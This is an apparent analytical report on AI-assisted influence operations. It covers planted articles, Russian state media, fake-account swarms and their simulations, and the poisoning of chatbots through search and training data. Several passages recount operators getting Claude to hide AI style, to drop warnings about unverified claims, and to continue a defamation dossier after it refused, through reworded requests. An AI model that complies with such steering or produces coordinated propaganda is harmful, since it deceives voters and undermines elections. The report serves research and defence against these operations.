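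This kind of seeding gets past an editor's usual checks. If a journalist had called the school, it would have confirmed that the event happened. It would have been more useful to ask the real education authority who had requested the event. Some of Dark Clark's other fakes, including supposedly leaked documents, did spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

The Peruvian case is weaker evidence about AI than its rating might suggest. Much of what OpenAI knows comes from reports that the operators wrote for their superiors, in which they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI confirmed that the stories appeared in the press, but a politician's response doesn't show how many readers changed their minds. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write the internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material, so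 they might have managed the school hoax without it.

### State and captured media

Some operators already control outlets, so they don't need to deceive one into publishing their material. Anthropic linked a Russian influence organisation called Politology to an operation in the Central African Republic, where Russians had their own radio station. Politology has roots in the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group. The operators of Dark Clark claimed credit for activities that investigators had linked to Politology, but OpenAI could not establish whether Politology was behind Dark Clark.

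The Wagner Group created and funded the station Radio Lengo Songo in 2017, according to an investigation by the research project All Eyes on Wagner. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, gave Claude a topic and talking points, usually in favour of Russia and against France. Claude turned them into radio scripts, social media posts and briefings, and the Russian speaker told it to avoid stylistic habits that would show the text was written by an AI. The station broadcast the material every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it.

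The operators also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a Russian state training programme for foreign journalists. Russian state material then reached listeners as ordinary national programming. Claude helped the operators control the station's staff. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and it helped decide which employees to keep, using scores the operators had given their articles. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

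Four other people used Claude as a kind of sub-editor for Russian state media, including Sputnik's services for Moldova, Latin America and Africa and RT's English-language newsroom. The RT employee used it to write headlines, captions and voiceover scripts from newswires and material put out by Russia's Defence Ministry and foreign intelligence service. At least one of these texts went on air. Other output reached far fewer people. Anthropic matched one Telegram post to Claude's text, and it had only about 2,000 views, so publishing through a large media organisation doesn't guarantee a large audience.

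AI adds the least reach to state media, because they already have an audience. It mainly increases output, since one employee can produce much more than before. Closing the employee's AI account removes that advantage, but the station can keep broadcasting. The main limit on state media is that many people know who owns them. A voter in Moldova who distrusts the Kremlin will probably discount a story from Sputnik, so the story may be more convincing if it seems to come from somewhere else.

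### How a story loses its origin

Source laundering hides where a claim started by passing it through several outlets. In the Moldovan case, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova gave Claude local news, polling data and opposition social media posts, and had it write articles in Russian. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published the articles, and a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories. A reader who saw the same story in three outlets could easily think three newsrooms had confirmed it. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

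Some arithmetic shows why this can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose a reader gives a story a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and believes that an outlet is three times as likely to run a true story as a false one. If three outlets have each investigated for themselves, the reader should multiply the odds by three for each outlet:

(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a 75% chance that the story is true

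If two of the outlets merely copied the first, only the first report counts as evidence:

(1/9) × 3 = 1/3, or a 25% chance

A reader who mistakes the copies for separate investigations will be 75% confident when the evidence supports only 25%. The reader is reasoning correctly from a false belief about where the reports came from.

Operators can also simply hide or falsify the source of their material. Malaysia Pulse republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, without attribution, so that they looked like independent Malaysian reporting. An Iranian operation attributed false claims to respected Western research institutions such as RAND and Brookings. Claude sometimes made this kind of work harder. In one case linked to Russian state media, it marked claims as unverified, but the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything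 as confirmed.

### Why coverage matters beyond its readers

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and that those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. We can't tell from this comparison how much the media coverage contributed, because operators who can get an article past an editor may also be more skilled in other ways.

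The effect of news coverage is hard to measure because editors tend to cover what people are already talking about. Outlets also compete for the same readers, so their choices affect each other. Researchers have usually had to look for chance events that resemble an experiment. In a lecture at the University of Vermont, King (2018) gave examples such as comparing places that receive the signal from a new television transmitter with places where a hill blocks it, or towns that got the Fox News channel with towns that did not.

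*How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports an experiment with 48 mostly small American media outlets. Between 2014 and 2016, groups of these outlets wrote and published articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on dates the researchers assigned at random. Since the dates did not depend on what was in the news, a consistent rise in discussion after publication must have come from the articles. The researchers counted Twitter posts about each article's specific subject and visits to the outlets' web pages. They also measured the national discussion on Twitter of the broader policy area.

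Discussion of the policy area rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 additional posts over the week. These figures imply that a normal day had about 21,000 posts:

13,166 / 0.627 ≈ 21,000

A normal week would then have about 147,000 posts, so the articles raised the week's discussion by roughly 9%. That is much less than 62.7% suggests, but still a large effect for a few small outlets to have on a national conversation. The effect was similar across parts of the population.

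This result makes a planted article more worrying than its readership alone would suggest. A column in a Florida weekly might get people elsewhere talking about its subject, even if they never see the column. That could be enough for an operator who mainly wants to change the topic of conversation. The column would not necessarily persuade anyone, because the 13,166 posts include arguments on both sides.

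But the outlets in the experiment were real news organisations that wrote their own articles for readers who had reason to trust them. The French agency's 70 sites had no such readers, so the result gives little reason to expect that publishing 8,913 articles on them would start a national conversation. A false byline in a real outlet is closer to what King and colleagues tested. But the experiment had several outlets publish on a chosen subject together, while Bogus Bylines placed an average of about six articles a month in about a dozen outlets worldwide. One such article would probably have a much smaller effect than the coordinated coverage, unless other journalists took up the story, as they did with the school event in Peru.

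## How networks of AI-run accounts simulate agreement

A planted article gains credibility from the outlet that prints it. An operator who can't place one in a reputable outlet can instead create many accounts that seem to belong to ordinary people and have them agree with each other. Readers may then change their minds because many people seem to hold a view, even if no single post would have persuaded them.

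### Why apparent agreement persuades

People go along with a group for two main reasons, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls informational and normative conformity, and fake accounts can cause both. In informational conformity, someone assumes the others are probably right. A resident who knows little about a proposed bypass and sees forty neighbours post in support might reasonably conclude it's a good idea. In normative conformity, someone agrees in order to be accepted, or at least to avoid a row. A resident who opposes the bypass might say nothing after seeing the same forty posts.

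In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many participants repeated it at least once. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts a 1990 version of the experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the pressure came from the participants' own group and 8% when it came from another group. A fake account that passes for a local should therefore have much more influence than an obvious outsider.

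Some people feel pressure even from machines. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), participants discussed a topic with one, three or five AI agents. One person (3%) reported feeling pressure in the group with one agent, four (12%) in the group with three and six (20%) in the group with five. These numbers are very small. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) also found that the share of agents in a group mattered. Participants resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but this resistance faded and even reversed as that share grew. They were most willing to adopt the AI's wording in the groups whose final consensus satisfied them least. Fake personas hide that they are machines, so they may not meet this resistance.

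### The majority illusion

People judge how common a view is from their friends and the accounts they follow. A view can seem much more common than it is if the people who hold it are unusually well connected. *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) named this effect the "majority illusion".

Suppose a village has 15 people, of whom three support a bypass and 12 oppose it. The three supporters run the shop, the pub and the school, so they know far more people than anyone else. Each opponent is friends with two supporters and one other opponent. Every opponent therefore sees that two of their three friends (67%) support the bypass, although only 20% of the village does.

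If the shopkeeper, the publican and the teacher instead oppose the bypass and three of the other villagers support it, support is still 20%, but nobody sees a majority in favour. Each of the 12 less connected villagers has at most one supporter among three friends. If villagers switch to supporting the bypass once more than half of their friends do, all 12 opponents switch in the first village and nobody switches in the second. Lerman and colleagues describe the same contrast in a network of 14 people with three supporters.

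The illusion can also occur in much larger networks. In artificial networks of 10,000 people, a view held by 5% could look like the majority view to 60–80% of members. In a real network of links between political blogs, a view held by 20% of the blogs could look like the majority view to 60–70% of them. The researchers chose which members held the view and reported results under the most favourable conditions, so the figures show what a network's structure allows, not how often the illusion happens. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) describes a smaller network, a karate club with 34 members. If eight suitably placed members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would see it in at least half of their friends.

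For an operator, a large number of badly placed accounts is a poor substitute for well-placed ones. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, 2026) proves that if opinions are scattered at random, the chance that most people see a minority opinion held by most of their contacts falls towards zero as the network grows. If opinions depend on how many connections people have, that chance can instead approach certainty, at least in networks that, like real ones, have a few very well-connected members.

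A new fake account has no followers, so its posts start with little or no audience. An operator can spend several months trying to win real followers. Fake accounts can also reply beneath popular posts, where people who don't follow them may see the replies, or inflate the view and like counts on someone else's post.

### From copied posts to separate characters

Platforms use the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for accounts that work together while misleading others about who runs them. Older bot networks did this by following scripts. Ballon's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) lists typical instructions, such as always retweeting a certain account or posting a prewritten message. A thousand copies of one sentence can push a hashtag up a platform's trending list, but anyone who reads a few will suspect a single author. Human staff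 can write more varied posts, but each person can run only so many accounts.

An AI agent can give each account its own character. One might be a nurse who worries about ambulance times, writes short, irritable posts and remembers an argument she had with a neighbour last month. Another might be a retired engineer who posts drainage figures. Both support the same proposed bypass without repeating each other's words.

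Variety among the accounts makes them look independent. A reader may mistake one operator's accounts for forty different residents, just as readers can mistake copied news reports for separate investigations.

Schroeder and colleagues call a group of such agents a malicious AI swarm. By their definition, the agents have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. They also adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

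### The argument about swarms

In the paper on swarms, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and 21 colleagues argue that a swarm could map a social network, find its communities and learn what each one believes. Its personas could then join those communities, win followers and introduce the same claim in each, using local slang and liking one another's posts. Members would seem to see both people like themselves and people from rival camps agreeing. The researchers think people change their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to believe than in response to evidence. Some members would repeat the claim themselves, and it could then spread without the swarm.

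Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author, describes this as a shift "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms", according to City St George's, the London university where he works. A swarm could also target a politician or journalist with abuse that looks like spontaneous public anger. The target might withdraw from public life before anyone worked out that AI ran the accounts.

The authors present these harms as conditional. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) acknowledges that full-scale swarms "remain theoretical". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, considers a hybrid more likely in the near term, in which AI supplies the volume and people supply local knowledge and credibility.

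The argument depends partly on how much reliance on human staff limited earlier campaigns. During the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this as evidence of the limits of campaigns run by people, while noting that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But more writers alone would not have brought the content to the other 99% of users. AI would help with that only if its personas were good at winning followers, which is much less certain than their ability to write.

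The authors also expect swarms to run millions of small tests to find out which messages work best. This would require an enormous audience. Suppose one version of a post gets likes from 2% of the people who see it and another from 3%. By the usual statistical standards, the number of views needed to tell them apart reliably is about

16 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.01² ≈ 3,900 for each version

A million such tests would take nearly eight billion views. A swarm could still learn from large differences between posts, or from a few tests on popular posts. But most influence operations get too few views to learn much this way.

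People may adapt too. If everyone knows that a crowd of strangers online could be one machine, its agreement will persuade fewer people. Kevin Leyton-Brown, who co-wrote the paper, thinks this would have a downside, because readers who distrust strangers may listen more to celebrities and less to real grassroots campaigns.

### Ten operators among fifty users

Testing a swarm on real people would be unethical, so researchers have built simulated social networks in which AI agents play both the operators and the public. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern California or the University of Naples, created 50 agents on a simulated version of X. They told ten of them to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles drawn from real Twitter users, half sympathetic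 to the campaign and half opposed. All 50 ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers compared three conditions, with three runs of 50 rounds each. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review results and propose strategies, which another agent combined into a shared plan.

Operators who knew only the goal directed 82% of their re-shares to one another, compared with about 18% if they had chosen at random among the other 49 agents. The share rose to 96% when they knew their teammates and was 94% when they also held meetings. Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing who is on the team can produce almost as much coordination as planning together.

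The researchers write that they gave the agents no explicit guidelines on coordination, but in an appendix they describe the prompt for agents who knew their teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, those agents were partly following instructions, which makes the result less surprising.

The ordinary users re-shared each operator post 0.75 times on average when the operators knew only their goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates and 1.19 times when they held meetings. The number of comments hardly changed, and the audience did not become more diverse. Sympathetic users usually adopted the hashtag on first contact with an operator, while opponents took longer. People can use a hashtag without agreeing with the campaign, so these results are evidence that the operators attracted attention but don't show that they persuaded anyone.

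The operators were also bad at sounding like different people. On a measure of textual similarity, their posts scored between 0.89 and 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users, and the score rose slightly as the operators coordinated more. A swarm is supposed to avoid this similarity. Better prompts or a mixture of models might produce more variety, but this experiment doesn't show that agents will vary their writing by default. Ballon reports that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents.

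### A campaign among 10,000 simulated users

In *IO Factory* (2026), Olejnik, Dong and colleagues simulated a much larger campaign, with 1,000 AI operators among 10,000 ordinary users and an AI manager that privately guided the operators. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the population to spreading messages and evaluating the results. One version was meant to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another was meant to reduce trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each version 13 times and compared every run with a matching one that had no operators or manager.

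Each simulated user had a score from 0 to 10 for the opinion in question. When a user saw a post, a language model rated how relevant and persuasive it was and identified which side it supported. A fixed formula then calculated the change in the user's score by multiplying the post's persuasiveness by the user's trust in the source and several other settings.

Compared with the runs without operators, trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, while trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. The two increases were each about 1.3% of the scale, and the fall was about 3.4%. In the runs with operators, one account in 11 belonged to the campaign, and about half of the users had some contact with it.

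The direction of these results was close to inevitable, because the formula moves users towards posts judged persuasive, and adding 1,000 accounts that all push one way tends to move the average that way. The size of the shift depends on settings the researchers chose. The comparison runs had no campaign, so the experiment can't show whether AI operators do better than scripted bots would.

Olejnik makes a stronger claim in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*: "AI systems can now operate the whole information campaign". He and his colleagues caution in their paper that its results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". Both statements can be true, because software can run a campaign that persuades nobody. In the simulation, people set the campaign's aims and limits, and the agents chose the individual actions. But the manager received running measurements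 of how users' opinions were changing, which no real operator has.

### Spreading, amplifying and countering

In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (2026), Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues at the University of Murcia in Spain compared three tactics for fake accounts: spreading a new claim, amplifying one that is already popular, and replying to people who repeat a popular claim to argue against it. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents each, varied the share of fake accounts from 0% to 45%, and ran every setting five times.

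One study measured reach as the share of ordinary users who read at least one message from a fake account. To measure belief, it gave a language model a user's profile and the posts that user had read, then had the model answer questions about the claim as that user would.

| Strategy | Topic | Reach | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading a new claim | Immigration | Low with few fake accounts, above 80% when 30% of accounts were fake | Agreement rose only with many fake accounts |
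| Amplifying a popular claim | China, Europe and the United States | Typically above 80%, even when 4% of accounts were fake | Little more than the rise that occurred without a campaign |
| Countering a popular claim | The Russia–Ukraine war | Above 90% in four of five runs when 4% of accounts were fake | Agreement fell, although it rose without a campaign |

Amplifying and countering reached more users because the fake accounts joined discussions that were already active, and this seems likely to carry over to real platforms. The comparison of how the strategies changed beliefs is much weaker, since each strategy had a different topic. The model may have been more likely to simulate people changing their minds about the war than about relations between China and the West. Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the strategy from that of the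 topic.

### What a simulated audience can't show

A simulated voter is either a language model with a short biography or a score that changes according to a formula. Unlike a real person, it doesn't scroll past most of what it sees, and it can't ask friends outside the platform about a strange claim. In *IO Factory*, the same model that wrote the operators' posts also rated how persuasive they were, and it may have rated its own writing too highly. None of these experiments compared a simulated audience's reactions with those of real people who read the same posts.

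Fake accounts also made up a very large share of these networks, at 20% of all accounts in the first USC study, 9% in *IO Factory* and at least 4% in every Murcia campaign. A thousand accounts on X are a tiny fraction of its users, but they could be a large part of one small discussion, such as the replies to a local councillor. The simulations may therefore be more relevant to small communities than to national opinion.

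Simulations are better suited to questions about the operators and the platform, such as whether agents divide up work without anyone directing them, or whether changing the feed would reduce the number of users who see a campaign. Researchers still need to check the answers against real networks, which so far look quite different from the simulated ones.

### Doppelgänger's October 2026 wave

Doppelgänger is a Russian operation known for copying the websites of real newspapers. The United States and the European Union have sanctioned the two companies that run it, the Social Design Agency and Structura. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a new wave of activity aimed at the US midterms, Israel's election and France's 2027 presidential race.

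Between 7 and 9 October, more than 50 fake personas on X, posing as Israelis and French voters, published one post each. Many of the posts linked to invented articles on copies of the Israeli site Walla! and the French publications Le Parisien and Le Point. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted the posts, without adding any text, in replies to popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, estimates that these accounts produced at least 150,000 quote-posts. The posts still drew little engagement from real users. By 10 October, X had suspended so many of the accounts that only about 38,000 quote-posts remained visible.

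This fell far short of a swarm. The personas were a month old and posted once, so they had no time to build a reputation or a following. Nearly all of the amplifying accounts had default profile pictures and names ending in random characters, and those that Alethea sampled were a few days old. The amplifying accounts wrote nothing, so they didn't need a language model. A reader might have thought a post with 3,000 quotes was popular, but not after looking at the accounts that had quoted it.

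Alethea is less worried about the individual posts than about infrastructure the operators can reuse. The operators had registered the copied news sites 17 months earlier and kept them in reserve. This patience would help them more if they also applied it to the personas.

### The Malaysian platform

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company that Anthropic linked to Malaysia Pulse, sold access to a platform with about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-84005. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to profile all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and royalty. Unlike Doppelgänger's disposable amplifier accounts, its accounts behaved like ordinary ones for a while before the operators used them.

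The operators used Claude mainly as a programmer and editor. It helped build the system for targeting constituencies, the software that ran the accounts and the dashboards that counted likes and views. It also worked on dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests, including after it recognised one dossier as political defamation, and the operators negotiated milder wording so the work could continue. Anthropic does not describe the operation as using a thousand agents that had their own memories, talked to voters and adjusted to their replies.

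Much of the system simulated popularity rather than agreement. Customers could choose how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million views to support Malaysia's prime minister on his account, though this doesn't show that he or his office ordered them. The dashboards recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but the operators had a commercial incentive to inflate the numbers, and Anthropic could not verify them.

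After the operation was exposed, the youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association, a political party, called it a threat and demanded an investigation, and the communications regulator began reviewing the matter, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) reports that by November the government had asked Anthropic for information. The operators had earlier sought a contract with the communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got one.

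A prime minister's account already has real followers and a central place in the network, so inflating its numbers avoids the problem that made Doppelgänger's personas so ineffective. The operator only has to make the account look more popular than it is. An extra million views may not change a voter's mind, though, because people expect a prime minister to have a large audience, and a view count doesn't show how many viewers agreed.

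## How planted text spreads through other AI systems

A planted page can influence people who never open it if a chatbot repeats its claims. These people chose to consult the chatbot, and they may not notice where the claims came from. This could help an operator with no audience reach the chatbot's users.

### Two routes into an answer

Planted text spreads more slowly through training. A developer collects billions of web pages, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removes duplicates and low-quality text. It trains a model to predict the remaining text, trains it further to answer questions, then tests and releases it. A page published today can't affect answers through training until a new model comes out, which usually takes months and can take over a year. The effect can last until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Users can't reliably learn from the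 model which pages a claim came from.

Developers can filter out sites they distrust. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers blocked domains linked to Russian state propaganda and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. Blocking a domain does not block copies of its articles on other sites.

Search is the faster route. When someone asks a question, the chatbot queries a search engine and gets back a list of pages. The model then writes its answer using the question and passages from some of those pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A planted page can affect answers as soon as the search engine indexes it, sometimes within hours. Because the model itself doesn't change, the page stops affecting answers if it disappears or falls in the rankings.

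In July 2026, Russia's Defence Ministry announced that its forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and Russian state media repeated the claim. By August, a model from the French company Mistral was giving users the same false claim, according to *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index, which studies online disinformation.

Ordinary businesses also want chatbots to mention them. Miller's *AI Manipulation* counts more than 50 companies that sell "generative engine optimisation", which means getting chatbots to find and cite a client's pages. An influence operation can use the same techniques.

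### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to reach people through chatbots. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a later count of 150 by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, much of it in translation.

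NewsGuard's report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. According to Pulse-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted about 6,000 a day that year but as many as 23,000 a day in a later month.

Few people seem to read the network's sites, one of which had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, The Decoder reports. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, had told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

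That remark shows that some propagandists have the idea, but not why Pravda's operators publish so much. Copying and translating articles by machine costs very little, so the operators may think it worthwhile even with few readers. They may also want impressive numbers for whoever pays them, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Some of the material reaches chatbots, whether or not that was the intention. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini used Pravda content in their answers without disclosing the network's links to Russia.

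### Why audits of chatbots disagree

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate a few weeks later in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and just four of those used the site to support the claim.

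How often the answers cited Pravda depended heavily on the question. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known false claims that reputable outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. Another five came from NewsGuard's audit, including one, listed in the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, about whether Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. These five produced 14 citations in 160 answers (9%). The last five matched details that appeared only in Pravda's stories about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and produced 20 citations in 160 answers (12.5%).

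Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, topics on which there is little reliable information. If no reputable outlet mentions a supposed laboratory, the search tool can only return the pages that do.

An audit can therefore get a high or low figure from the same chatbot. Suppose the chatbot repeats a false claim in 40% of answers about data voids and 2% of answers about anything else. An audit that asks only about data voids will report 40%. If a tenth of the questions concern data voids, the result will be

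0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

Neither figure measures how often ordinary users get a false answer, because that depends on how many of their questions fall into data voids. AI companies could work this out from their records, but outside researchers can't.

The choice of questions doesn't explain the whole gap between the two audits. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had been replies to NewsGuard's questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13%, not 33%. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues accuse it of wording questions to get past safety filters and of counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check how much either practice mattered.

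Audits from 2026 vary just as widely. The British think tank Demos took 50 narratives from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation, according to Euronews (2026). Prigozhin created the foundation, and the EU has sanctioned it. GDI asked only about known data voids. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, asked about global conflicts and counted citations, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026).

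| Audit | Questions | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 (Sadeghi and Blachez) | False stories spread by Pravda | False claim repeated | 33% |
| Harvard journal, 2025 (Alyukov and colleagues) | A mixture of well-known and obscure claims | False claim supported | 5% |
| FDD, 2026 (AllSides) | Global conflicts | State-aligned source cited | 57% |
| Demos, 2026 (Miller) | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Claim supported or amplified | 16.6% |
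| GDI, 2026 | Data voids only | Contested or false claim repeated, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5), 71% (Mistral Large) |

The 57% and 70% figures are less alarming than they sound, because a chatbot can cite a state outlet to say that it is wrong, and GDI's figure includes answers that warned the user. GDI found that Mistral stated the claims it repeated as fact 48% of the time, and Claude 28% of the time. Multiplying these by the shares in the table gives about 34% of all Mistral's answers and 20% of Claude's. Those rates are still high, but GDI chose the questions that chatbots were most likely to get wrong.

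In the Demos audit, another 31% of answers used the foundation's claims without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). An answer that leaves out the origin may mislead readers even if it doesn't endorse the claim, because readers can't take the source into account.

A single test can also give a misleading result. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye. Some answers said there was no evidence that it had, some attributed the claim to the Defence Ministry, with or without a caveat, and some stated it as fact.

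Chatbots did better in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They mostly pushed back against false narratives from foreign states. The AI summaries above search results also pushed back most of the time, but did worse than the chatbots. This matters because people see those summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot.

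Reporters Without Borders instead asked chatbots for material from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Most supplied it, some only after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This is a problem for the sanctions, but someone who asks for an article from RT knows its source.

### Whether data voids are an accident

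Alyukov and colleagues treat the Pravda citations mainly as a sign of gaps in reliable information rather than of successful manipulation. Lawfare describes a more deliberate process, in which the Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads a story across so many fringe sites that it eventually appears in search results. These explanations are compatible, because an operation can deliberately publish stories where reliable information is missing.

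The best argument that the Pravda network doesn't deliberately target data voids is that it copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, including those that Western media cover heavily. If it were targeting data voids, we would expect it to concentrate on obscure topics. But a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill some data voids without targeting them, because some of its articles will happen to be about things nobody else has covered.

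The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If the main problem is missing information, reliable outlets could fill the gaps, although this won't always be enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published articles about them. Another option is to stop chatbots from reading certain sites. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13), though the test was too small to rule out a benefit. Claude may have found the same claims on sites not on the list.

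Web search has made these problems more common in one respect. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that by September 2025 chatbots no longer declined to answer NewsGuard's questions, but sometimes confused established publications with Russian lookalikes. Fake newspaper sites such as Doppelgänger's copies could therefore mislead a chatbot even if few people visit them.

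### State media and the language of the question

Governments that control their media put large amounts of text online, and this seems to affect what models learn. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million documents in an open collection of Chinese-language training text, or 1.64% of the collection, contained passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of them in the collection.

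To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two collections had weaker effects in the same direction. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democracy.

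Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer without knowing which language it came from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese version 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions. The study also covered 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly there. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

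The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and text by ordinary Chinese speakers may also favour China more than English text does. The training experiment makes state media a more convincing explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese pages. The researchers think most of this influence has been unintentional so far.

State media matter most in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in a large English training collection, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. Some of these outlets are editorially independent public broadcasters. Outlets under government control supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The final jump in their share occurred mostly because independent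 publishers blocked the programs that collect pages for AI training. Publishers have good reasons to do this, but it leaves models with a larger share of text from governments that want it copied.

The sources that chatbots cite when they search also vary with the language of the question. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that in 16 countries, state-controlled media received 16.7% of citations to the country's own outlets when users asked in the national language, and 6.0% when they asked in English. NewsGuard's *Reports* gives a smaller gap for false claims that favour China, which chatbots spread 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

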